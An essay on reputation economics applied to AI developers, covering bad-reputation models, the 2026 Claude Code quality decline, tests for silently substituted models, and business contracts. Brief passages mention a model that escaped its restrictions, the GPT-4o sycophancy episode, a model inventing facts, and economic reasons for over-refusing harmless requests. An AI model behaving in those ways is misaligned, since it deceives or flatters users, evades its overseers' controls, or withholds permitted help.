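In the cases discussed so far, wanting a good reputation was at worst useless, but Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in *Bad Reputation* (2003) that it can destroy a market even when the seller is honest.

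Their example is a car mechanic. Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair. A dishonest one always replaces the engine. Motorists come one at a time, and each sees which repairs the mechanic did before but not whether they were necessary. The right repair is worth 1 to a motorist, the wrong one −2, and staying away 0. If an honest mechanic always does the right repair, a motorist gains on average from hiring a mechanic whose chance of being dishonest is below two thirds.

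Motorists start out believing there is a 10% chance that a mechanic is dishonest. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine and an honest one replaces half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. After four replacements in a row, the probability has risen to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. A fifth would raise it to 78%, and motorists would stop coming. An honest mechanic who has replaced four in a row and cares about the future will therefore do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine, because a dishonest mechanic never does tune-ups.

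Motorists foresee this and stay away at 64%, because they would get the same repair whatever was wrong with the car, which is worth −0.5 on average. A mechanic at 47% is then one engine replacement away from losing all business, so the same reasoning applies there. It also applies at each step down to 10%, so nobody hires the mechanic at all. A mechanic who did not care about the future would have done the right repair every time and had plenty of customers.

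An AI model that refuses too many requests looks like a case of this. A careless developer's model answers everything, including dangerous questions about biology, so a careful developer may have its model refuse harmless questions too, to avoid any resemblance. But users usually know when their questions are harmless, so they notice an unnecessary refusal at once. Many also use the model daily, and Ely and Välimäki found that the market need not collapse if the customer also has a long-term interest in the relationship. The theory therefore predicts some excess caution, aimed at journalists and regulators who see shocking answers but not the useful ones that were lost. It does not predict that users will leave, and Anthropic's have not, despite its strict biological safeguards.

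Withholding alarming findings is the more worrying case. A developer that looks hard for hidden misalignment will find more of it than one that barely looks. If the public treats each published finding as evidence that the model is dangerous, a careful developer can protect its reputation by looking less or publishing less. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a clean report reflects a safe model or a cursory search, just as a motorist could not tell whether a mechanic's previous customer needed a new engine.

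There are hints of this pressure. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Amodei was careful to say that no incident caused the November delay, which may reflect the same pressure. Pausing after an incident is right, but it can look worse than pausing without one, which gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about the incident or not to pause.

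Even so, developers have published a lot of bad news. OpenAI disclosed that its model had escaped its restrictions, and Hubinger publicly admitted that Anthropic had no plan. Anthropic's prospectus is full of warnings, but a strategic developer would have included them too, because a company can be sued for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion despite these warnings. Developers would feel even less pressure to hide findings if they reported how many tests they had run and how hard they had looked, because readers could then take a long list of problems as a sign of effort.

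## When does a firm run its reputation down, and have AI developers done so?

A firm milks its reputation when it lowers quality while buyers still trust it and pay for high quality. In the premium formulas, buyers who discover a lapse leave for good, however much they trusted the firm before. Real buyers often give a firm with a good record the benefit of the doubt, so it loses less from a lapse.

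### Coasting on a good name

Suppose customers are unsure whether a developer has the skill to work carefully. Careful work lowers the chance of a bad year from 30% to 10% and costs $200 million a year. Customers assume that skilled developers are always careful and unskilled ones never are. Each percentage point of customers' confidence that the developer is skilled is worth $100 million in future profit.

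Care reduces the chance of a bad year by 20 percentage points, so its value to a skilled developer is a fifth of the difference between customers' belief after a good year and their belief after a bad one.

| Belief at the start | After a good year | After a bad year | Value of careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3% | $19 million |
| 50% | 56.3% | 25.0% | $625 million |
| 90% | 92.0% | 75.0% | $341 million |
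| 99% | 99.2% | 97.1% | $43 million |

Taking care is worthwhile only while customers' belief in the developer is between about 11% and 95%. Outside that range, one year's results change belief little, because customers barely notice a good year when belief is low and explain away a bad one when it is high. If customers never realized that the developer had stopped taking care, a developer that started at 99% could continue that way for more than a decade, on average, before care became worthwhile again.

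Customers who understand these incentives will not pay for care from a developer that they expect to coast. This makes a top reputation worth less, so a developer at 90% has less reason to work towards one. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) shows that this effect can remove the incentive entirely, so that a skilled firm never takes care. Care can survive if customers always suspect that an unskilled owner may have taken over unnoticed, because the firm then has to keep proving that it is skilled. Frequent new models and staff departures may also sustain care at AI developers by keeping customers uncertain about what they are buying.

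The 2001 paper also considers who buys a departing firm's name. Skilled buyers tend to want an average name they can improve, while unskilled buyers prefer either a cheap bad name or a very good one they can run down.

### Why reputations wear out

A strategic developer that imitates a committed one will eventually lose its reputation if buyers see only noisy evidence of its conduct and it would gain by cheating buyers who trust it. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*.

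Suppose that after many years buyers still thought a strategic developer might well be committed. If the two types behaved differently, buyers would have been able to tell them apart by then, so they must expect both to be careful. But then a bad result hardly changes buyers' opinion, because they attribute it to bad luck. The developer can therefore be less careful with little damage to its reputation. If it keeps doing so, buyers eventually see enough evidence to learn that it is strategic.

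The theorem doesn't give a date for this. Fudenberg and Levine's result guarantees that a patient developer can profit from its reputation for a long time before then. After that, buyers can still keep the developer careful by threatening to leave, but they no longer believe it would be careful without the threat.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The kind of news that reaches buyers also affects whether a good reputation makes a firm complacent. In *Reputation for Quality* (2013), Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn model a firm whose quality changes gradually with its past effort. In one version, buyers learn only from breakthroughs, which only a high-quality firm can produce. A firm that has just had a breakthrough gains almost nothing from another, so it shirks until its reputation has faded, then works again.

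In another version, buyers learn only from breakdowns, which only a low-quality firm suffers. The firm with the best reputation then has the most to lose and works hardest, while one that has already had a breakdown may give up. When the news is less conclusive, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find conditions under which firms work when their reputation is low or middling and shirk when it is high.

An AI developer's reputation for ability comes largely from breakthroughs, such as an impressive new model. Its reputation for safety depends more on avoiding breakdowns, so a trusted developer should have a stronger reason to be careful than a less trusted one. But this reason is weak, however trusted the developer is, if a careless developer can expect to go 50 years without a disaster.

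### More to steal

A good reputation can also increase what a firm gains by cheating, because people entrust more to it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study this effect in markets where AI agents sell services under names they can easily replace. An agent can serve its clients honestly, or take some of what they entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

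Suppose an agent earns 1% a month on the money it handles, and that after a theft it would need $500 and a year without income to re-establish itself. A new agent that handles $100 would give up about $512 to steal it. An established agent could steal the $10,000 it handles and give up only about $1,700, so it comes out ahead. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring an agent to post a deposit proportional to the business it handles, which it would forfeit if it cheated. This deters theft but makes honest work more expensive.

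A frontier developer cannot change its name so easily. But its customers also give it more access to their code, passwords and payments as they come to trust it.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model reads and edits a user's files. In early 2026 many users complained that it had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

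On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. More thinking generally gives better results, but some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and said it had reversed it on 7 April.

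The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later step, which left the model without the reasons for its earlier actions and made it repeat itself. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Some users ran into the bug constantly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

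On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic gave its full explanation of Claude Code's decline fifty days after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then implied that some changes had been for users' benefit. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), welcomed the explanation but said that developers most need to hear about a problem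 while it is happening.

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation. It also promised to have more staff use the public version of the tool, test every change to the model's standing instructions more broadly, and introduce risky changes gradually.

### What users measured

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer, and Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of these records, containing 234,760 actions by the model. Before mid-February, the model read an average of 6.6 files for each one it edited. After 8 March, the average was 2.0, and the model made about a third of its edits without reading the file first.

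PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude itself wrote the analysis. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, objected that Anthropic had stopped showing the model's reasoning in these records, which could make the model appear to be thinking less. This is a good objection to Laurenzo's estimates of reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the model read fewer files. Laurenzo's own work could also have changed over the same period, and one team's records can't show how common the problem was.

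The analysis also dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Cherny suggested that a feature introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to think, had contributed to the decline. He later reported to another user that the model had invented facts at steps where it had done no reasoning, even though the user had chosen high effort. Anthropic's explanation of 23 April does not mention this fault, so the explanation may be incomplete.

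Other measurements disagree about the size of the decline. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, far more than Anthropic's 3%. The two figures measure different things, and TrustedSec's combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Another firm, Veracode, found hardly any decline in Claude's results, with security flaws in 52% of the tasks it gave to the newest model, compared with 51% for an older one. OpenAI's models did much better, at about 30%.

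### Choice, mistake or saving?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. It had a strong motive to do so, because subscribers pay a fixed fee however long the model thinks. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) cites Laurenzo's estimate that one month's use would have cost $42,121 at the standard price per token, about 105 times the $400 subscription. If serving a model costs about 15% of its price, as Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest, that use still cost the company about $6,300, though few subscribers use the tool so heavily.

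Anthropic was also short of computing power. It told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's service for developers was available only 98.95% of the time and that the market price of renting AI chips had risen 48%.

Other incidents raised the same suspicion. Three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company sent some requests to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often. Anthropic acknowledged the problem around 9 September, in a notice quoted by Willison (2025), and published a full explanation on 17 September, according to *Model output quality*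 (2025), its public log of the incident. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand, a denial that InfoQ (2025) also quotes.

OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming tool, Codex, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that its engineers found no single large cause, but that older hardware gave slightly worse results, the model did worse after repeatedly summarising a long conversation, and a bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers missed at least one fault, which johnzfitch, an outside developer, traced in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security feature that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October. The developer reported it on 8 January 2026, more than two months after the investigation ended.

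In Google's best-known case, the company openly began sending requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version in May 2025. Google presented this as an upgrade, but some developers had chosen the March version by its date so that the model would not change.

| Lapse | A deliberate choice? | A mistake? | A saving for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower effort | Yes | Anthropic later said so | Yes, less computing per task |
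| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Only the single deletion | Yes, a bug | The plan would have saved computing, but the bug used more |
| Claude Code, word limits | Yes | Anthropic missed the harm in testing | Yes, shorter answers |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | No evidence of it | Yes, three bugs | Anthropic denies any link to demand |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Partly, as with the older hardware | Partly | Possibly, from using older hardware for longer |
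| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Yes | Some users thought so | Possibly, with one version fewer to run |

The evidence is clearest about intent. The lower default effort was announced in the release notes, a copy of which appears in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, although *The Claude Code Nerf* claims that no release note mentioned it. Users also saw a message about it in the program. A firm that wanted to lower quality secretly would not have announced the change. Anthropic was less open about the word limits, which are missing from the 16 April notes in its *Changelog* (2026).

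The evidence also counts against a cost-cutting motive for the deletion bug. Repeatedly deleting the reasoning forced the system to reprocess text it could have reused, which used up customers' allowances faster and increased Anthropic's computing use. But the single deletion Anthropic intended would have saved some computing, and a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that the aim was to save money and that speed was an excuse.

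Public evidence can't show whether Anthropic lowered effort to make responses faster or to cut costs, because less thinking does both. On 7 April, Anthropic restored high effort for business plans and for customers who pay for each token. Individual subscribers on fixed fees got it back in the week of 20 April, according to the company's later release notes. This order suggests that Anthropic was trying to save computing power, but a company that put its most demanding customers first would have chosen the same order.

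Of these cases, the lower default effort comes closest to milking, since subscribers paid the same fee for less thinking. But milking depends on buyers not knowing, and Anthropic had told them. A shortage of chips and a misjudgment of what customers would accept explain its actions at least as well as a plan to exploit them does.

*The Claude Code Nerf* counts five such episodes at Anthropic in eight months and treats the pattern as a warning. The frequency suggests weak testing, but it is poor evidence of intent because users complain only about mistakes that make a product worse.

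### Catching a silent change

Companies that resell access to a model, or run a freely downloadable one for others, can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model under the same name. Researchers have developed several ways to detect these substitutions.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, check whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve by running a genuine copy themselves. For each question, they get one answer from the company and many from their own copy, then rank the answers by how well the genuine model predicts their wording. If the company is serving that model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If too many of its answers across many questions fall near one end, it is serving a different model.

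TokenRhythm Technologies, in *API-TAIL* (2026), instead looks for a few answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to give. Honest companies use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less likely under the genuine model. The test corrects for this overall shift and then counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely, which probably came from another model.

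*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, and needs no copy of the model. The questions are about facts so obscure that the model has barely learned them. The model often gives the same answer each time, sometimes the same wrong one, while other models answer differently. Checking a reseller of GPT-6 Astra this way costs about 67 cents.

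| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | 5% by design | None, when 10% of answers came from another model, in *API-TAIL*'s comparison |
| Unusual answers (*API-TAIL*) | At most 6.9% for any of 26 services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, when 10% of answers came from another model |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | 0 of 16 | 155 of 155, when all answers came from another model |

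The rank test does badly here partly because *API-TAIL* made it allow for honest differences in settings, while Zhu and colleagues designed it for a company known to use the same settings as the auditor. In one setting, *API-TAIL*'s own test never caught an older version of the same model, even with 400 questions. Zero false alarms in 16 trials is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a test that wrongly flagged 17% of honest services would still raise none about one time in twenty. In the field, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services.

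These tests do little to check the developer itself. The first two need a downloadable model, which excludes the main models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Fang and colleagues treat the developer's official service as the standard, so if the developer changes its model, the standard changes too. An auditor could save the answers from launch day and repeat the questions later, which might expose a secretly replaced model. But the test is designed to ignore changes in settings and instructions, and in Claude Code, Anthropic changed only the settings, the instructions and the program around the model.

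Repeating a benchmark every day would catch such changes if they were large. But if a model's success rate fell from 60% to 57%, an auditor would need about 4,200 separate tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At 50 tasks a day, that would take 12 weeks before the change and 12 weeks after. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that one daily tracker still reported normal performance when Laurenzo's analysis appeared. Laurenzo detected the change by measuring how the model worked as well as whether it succeeded, which was possible only because Claude Code keeps its records on the user's computer.

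### Punishing a firm that may be innocent

Customers often have to respond to a lapse before they know its cause. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem among firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so it can't tell whether cheating or weak demand caused a low price. Whenever the price falls too low, the firms start a price war for a fixed time. They do this even though in equilibrium nobody has cheated, because firms would profit from cheating if low prices went unpunished.

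We can apply this to the trust game, in which a trusted developer earns 2 a round from careful work and 3 from careless work, and a distrusted one earns 1. Suppose each round lasts a quarter, the discount factor is 0.97, and careful developers have a noticeable lapse in 10% of quarters. After any lapse, customers withdraw their trust for a fixed time. The table shows the shortest withdrawal that keeps the developer careful.

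| Chance of a lapse if careless | Quarters without trust | Share of time a careful developer goes without trust |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 23% |
| 30% | 13 | 57% |
| 20% | No length is enough | – |

When careless work causes only slightly more lapses than careful work, customers have to punish lapses for longer, and most of the punishment falls on careful developers. In the last row, a penalty large enough to deter carelessness would hit a careful developer so often that the developer would gain nothing from being trusted.

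A detailed explanation lets customers punish more accurately. Anthropic gave dates, version numbers and the exact words of the instruction it had added, any of which could embarrass it if wrong. A user quoted by InfoQ checked and reported that the length limits were still there after the company said it had removed them.

But customers should not forgive every lapse that turns out to be a bug. A developer that skimps on testing will have more unintended bugs, and if customers excused them, it would have no reason to test more. Ideally, the penalty would depend on how much care the developer had taken, but outsiders can seldom see that. Anthropic's promise to have more of its staff use the exact public version is useful evidence about its care, because it suggests that too few had used it before.

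Compensation, like the warranties MacLeod recommends, can punish a developer without its customers having to leave. Resetting usage limits was a small form of compensation, but it gave nothing to subscribers who had already cancelled.

In the spring of 2026, customers as a whole hardly punished Anthropic for a seven-week decline in quality. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters despite complaints and cancellations. Revenue might have grown faster without them, but a developer watching that quarter would not have concluded that such a decline seriously hurts revenue.

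### From lapses users feel to lapses they don't

A drop in quality is some evidence about a developer's safety work, because both depend on testing, honesty about problems and resisting commercial pressure. The evidence is weak if every developer has such lapses. Suppose one developer in five neglects safety, and 80% of those developers have a serious quality lapse in a given year, compared with 60% of the rest. Seeing a lapse then raises the chance that a developer neglects safety from 20% to only 25%.

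The Claude Code episode is better evidence about detection. Thousands of paying customers used the tool every day and had good reason to complain, yet Anthropic took weeks to establish what was wrong, and its own tests at first showed nothing. A fault in a model's safeguards against misuse, or in the protection of its files from theft, might not bother any customer and could last much longer. Anthropic takes testing seriously by the industry's standards, but it also released a harmful change after weeks of tests had found no problem. This is a reason to doubt any developer's assurance that rests on its own tests finding nothing.

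Quality and safety can also move in opposite directions. In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users in its trials had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway and withdrew it within days, after a public outcry. A developer guided only by the satisfaction of those trial users would have kept the less safe version.

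Complaints about slow or forgetful models could even weaken safety if a developer fixed those problems by taking engineers and chips from safety work that no customer would miss.

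## Do business customers hold developers to a higher standard?

An unhappy subscriber to a programming tool can complain or cancel. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on the same models can also test each new version on its own work, negotiate the price and write conditions into its contract. Anthropic depends on such customers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. If business customers punish carelessness more effectively than the public does, they might keep a developer careful, which would benefit everyone.

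### Promises that no court enforces

In MacLeod's example of an ordinary contract, a truck's cooling fails and its shipment of fruit arrives in poor condition. The buyer can sue for the difference in value, even though the seller did its best. A court can enforce such a contract because the damage is easy to see. A promise to develop AI carefully is much harder to enforce because a judge would have to decide how much testing was enough.

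Two businesses can still rely on such a promise if both gain by continuing to deal with each other. Economists call this a relational contract. It usually combines terms that a court would enforce, such as a price, with understandings that only the partners can enforce. For example, a developer may fix a customer's problems quickly because it expects more work in return.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) and Levin (2003) worked out how much a relationship like this can enforce. Each side keeps its word only if breaking it would gain less than the relationship is worth to that side. Adding the two sides together gives the condition

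total temptation to break promises ≤ S/r,

where r is the discount rate and S is the yearly surplus, meaning what the partners gain together minus what each could gain from its best alternative. A very profitable relationship can therefore enforce very little if both partners could do almost as well elsewhere.

### A bank and its developer

Suppose a bank uses a developer's models for customer service. Careful work is worth $100 million a year to the bank and costs the developer $60 million, so together they gain $40 million. The bank could gain $25 million a year with a rival's models, and the developer could earn $5 million by serving someone else. Staying together therefore produces a surplus of $10 million a year, which is worth $40 million today at a discount rate of 25%. The developer could save only $20 million by being careless for a year, so the relationship is valuable enough to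 keep the developer careful.

The table shows how this changes with the alternatives. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Bank's alternative | Developer's alternative | Yearly surplus | Value at stake today | Enough to deter a saving of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 5 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| A better rival appears | 33 | 5 | 2 | 8 | No |
| A better rival appears, but switching costs the bank 25 | 33 | 5 | 2 | 28 | Yes |
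| Another customer offers more for the developer's chips | 25 | 12 | 3 | 12 | No |

In the third row, the bank would pay the $25 million a year from now, which adds $20 million to what the two sides would lose today if they parted. The last row resembles the market of late 2026, when chips were scarce and a developer that lost one customer could probably find another.

The condition shows only that some arrangement would work. Suppose the bank simply pays $67 million a year and threatens to leave if the work is careless. The developer then earns $2 million a year more than it could elsewhere, which is worth $8 million today, so it will do careless work to save $20 million, even if it loses the contract. This is Klein and Leffler's repeat-purchase mechanism, in which only the seller's share of the surplus gives it a reason to do careful work. The bank could fix this by raising the price to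 $70 million.

The bank could also keep the price at $67 million but hold back $15 million until the end of the year, and pay it only if the work was good. A careless developer would then lose the $15 million as well as the $8 million of future profit, which is more than it saves. The bank might be tempted to keep the $15 million even if the work was good, but it would then lose a relationship worth $32 million to it. That potential loss makes its promise to pay more credible, so the bank's share of the surplus also helps deter carelessness.

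MacLeod concludes that the repeat-purchase mechanism is generally not the most efficient relational contract, and that paying for performance often does better. Wu and Roe found the same in laboratory markets with 1,313 trades. Excluding the sessions in which the experimenters enforced every promise, trade was most efficient when buyers could freely change the price after seeing the quality, and least efficient when they could only take their business elsewhere. Buyers who could freely change the price reduced it in 58% of trades and added a bonus in 12%.

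Even a well-designed arrangement can fail when circumstances change. Benjamin Klein, who developed the repeat-purchase model with Leffler, described in 1996 a "self-enforcing range" of conditions in which both partners do better by keeping their word. With $15 million held back, the developer stays careful as long as it could gain no more than $23 million by neglecting the bank. If its engineers could earn an extra $30 million on another project one year, the arrangement would fail, even though neither partner had become less honest. Holding back $25 million would have prevented this. In Klein's account, partners choose contract terms that keep them within the range under the conditions they think likely. This is difficult in a market where a rival may release a better model at any time.

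### How easily can customers leave?

Many of Anthropic's business customers can still leave at short notice, although those that accept its discounted multi-year contracts cannot cancel their minimum spend, according to Kahn. In *Anthropic*, the investment research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $10.8 billion in June. But sales grew faster, so the September figure equals about ten and a half weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate, down from twelve weeks in June.

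Customers often have a second supplier ready. Sacra reports that companies commonly use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Many also buy through cloud platforms that sell competing models. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

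Analysts disagree about how hard it would be for Anthropic's customers to switch to a rival. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that businesses have built Claude Code so deeply into their testing, release and compliance procedures that they would keep it even if a rival had a better model. It says switching costs outlast a lead on benchmarks, which fades within 6 to 12 months. In the interview with Morningstar, Rolfes instead said that Anthropic still had to create switching costs by becoming part of more of its customers' operations.

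Figures on how many customers leave would help settle this, but the closest published measure is ambiguous. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. The figure would be the same if half of them had left and the rest were spending 18 times as much.

Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing legal contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product of its own, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook moved because its supplier had become its competitor, and carelessness had little to do with it. The case shows that a company can rebuild a specialised product around another developer's models when it has a strong enough reason.

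### Does easy exit make a developer more careful?

A customer who pays by use can punish a lapse within days. It can also choose how severe the punishment is, for example by moving a fifth of its work to another supplier and returning it when the problem is fixed. Such partial penalties resemble the price reductions that worked well in Wu and Roe's experiment. Using two suppliers also makes lapses easier to notice, because the customer can give both the same task and compare the results.

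The largest customers could quickly put pressure on a developer. Sacra reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. A developer would probably answer questions from such a customer that it would ignore from a subscriber.

But customers who can leave easily also leave for reasons unrelated to how careful the developer is. Suppose a customer has a 30% chance each year of moving to a cheaper model, however careful the developer has been. At a discount rate of 25%, each $1 of yearly profit from that customer is worth $1.27 to the developer today, compared with $4 if the customer would stay for as long as the work was good. The chance that a customer will leave anyway therefore weakens the incentive to be careful in the same way as the chance that the whole game will end. New customers can offset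 this only if they choose the developer partly for its record of care.

Lock-in keeps the relationship valuable but makes the customer's threat to leave less believable. If switching would cost a bank $25 million and the bank discounts the future at 25%, it will not leave over a lapse that costs it less than $5 million a year, even if a rival is otherwise just as good. The bank bears the switching cost, so that cost deters the developer only if the contract turns it into something the developer can lose, such as a payment the bank holds back.

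Minimum-spend contracts mostly lack this feature. If a customer uses $10 million of AI a year and has promised to pay for at least $8 million, it can withdraw only $2 million before the contract ends. Just after signing, the profit the developer could lose on the guaranteed part is worth only about two-thirds as much to it under a three-year contract as under a one-year contract. At a discount rate of 25%, losing $1 of yearly profit costs the developer $4 in today's money if the loss starts in one year and $2.56 if it starts in three. The contract weakens the threat less if the customer can end it when quality falls. The customer should ask for this right before signing, when it has the most power.

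### What can a contract cover?

Contracts work best for qualities that both sides can measure. Business software contracts often promise that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time, and refund part of the fee if it is not. The 98.95% availability reported for Anthropic's developer service in the spring of 2026 amounts to about seven and a half hours of downtime in a 30-day month, while a promise of 99.9% would allow 43 minutes. The customer can time the outages itself, so neither side needs to trust the other.

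Suppliers of business software also commonly limit their liability, often to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $20 million through a fault in the model could recover only $1 million. The supplier's incentive to prevent such faults then has to come mostly from the threat of losing the customer's future business rather than from the threat of a lawsuit.

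Some customers may have negotiated the right to inspect a developer's security or testing, but these contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how common these rights are or how often customers use them. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* says reliability and security are among the qualities under intense scrutiny in this market. This is an analyst firm's judgment rather than a count of what buyers check.

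Before buying a new model, a business can run it on tasks the business has already completed and compare the answers. This is a good way to find unreliable models, but it is poor at finding hidden misalignment. Better tools could make some checks easier. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a customer verify mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the model. It could expose cases where a provider silently substitutes a different model, which are hard to catch from outside, but Sacra reports that Anthropic has no plans to deploy it. It would not show how carefully the developer had trained the model.

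### Trust or check?

A customer that has never caught its supplier cutting corners may question whether checks are still worth paying for. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly choose whether to check, and defines trust as checking less often. Each developer sells either safe or unsafe AI to a user for ten rounds. Some users adopt it without ever checking, some never adopt it, and others check every round and stop using it if it is unsafe. A more trusting group checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, and after that only a quarter of the time. A more suspicious group instead checks less often once it has seen three unsafe rounds. Over time, users and developers copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

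In the main example, a safe product is worth 4 a round to the user and an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm. The developer receives 4 for each round of use, and either spends 0.5 on safety or pays a penalty of 0.1 for being unsafe. If the user never checks, the developer earns 3.5 a round by being safe and 3.9 by being unsafe. If the user checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and then nothing, an average of 0.39 a round. With these figures, a developer that cannot tell which users check will be safe as long as more than about 11% of them do.

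Checking benefits everyone but costs only the users who do it. When all developers are safe, users who never check do best, so others copy them until too few users check to keep developers safe. Bashir and colleagues find that developers stay safe if checking costs very little. If it costs 0.5 a round, an eighth of what a safe product is worth, developers swing between safe and unsafe. At a cost of 1, users eventually abandon the technology and developers remain unsafe. Universal trust in safe developers is stable only if the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety.

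The safe outcome is more robust when users and developers learn by trial and error instead of copying one another. Developers then stay mostly safe at a cost of 1 because enough users keep checking, but safety still collapses at a cost of 2.

Business customers are well placed to be the minority that checks. Tests costing $50,000 a year would equal half the AI budget of a customer spending $100,000, but only 0.5% of the budget of one spending $10 million. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue, so customers who check could easily account for more than 11% of it.

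However, the model makes checking developers easier than it really is. Every check in the model reveals whether a developer is safe, whereas a bank tests mainly for what matters to the bank. A developer in the model also stays either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so it cannot build a good reputation and then exploit it by cutting corners once its users become less careful.

### Who pays for a safer model?

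In Tsoy's model, a developer gains from safety only through the fees its clients pay. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each client over a fee. The clients next add safety training with their own data and then compete for customers.

Competition pushes clients to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit with the developer. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from other agencies, so it gains more than the industry as a whole does.

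The developer's position is different because its training helps every client at once, and it has to share the benefit with them. Suppose that bargaining gives the developer half the gain, and that quadrupling its training only doubles the value to its clients. As long as the clients still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer does a quarter of the training that would maximize joint profit.

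Charging by the token makes this worse. A per-token fee raises a client's cost on every sale, so the client loses business to its rivals, and this limits how much the developer can charge. With five clients that sell moderately similar products, the developer would do only 18% of the ideal amount of training. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from per-token fees. A fixed fee plus a token price just high enough to cover computing costs would give a developer a stronger reason to invest in safety.

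In this model, clients make up for the safety work the developer leaves undone, so their own products end up just as safe, but at a higher cost. That is reassuring for problems clients can fix, such as a chatbot's legal advice, which a travel agency can correct with its own data. But clients can't make up for missing precautions that only the developer can take, such as protecting a model from theft.

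Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety never reduces the total amount of safety training, although a very strict one could drive clients or the developer out of the market. The finding assumes that the regulator can enforce the rule perfectly.

### Do customers' demands protect anyone else?

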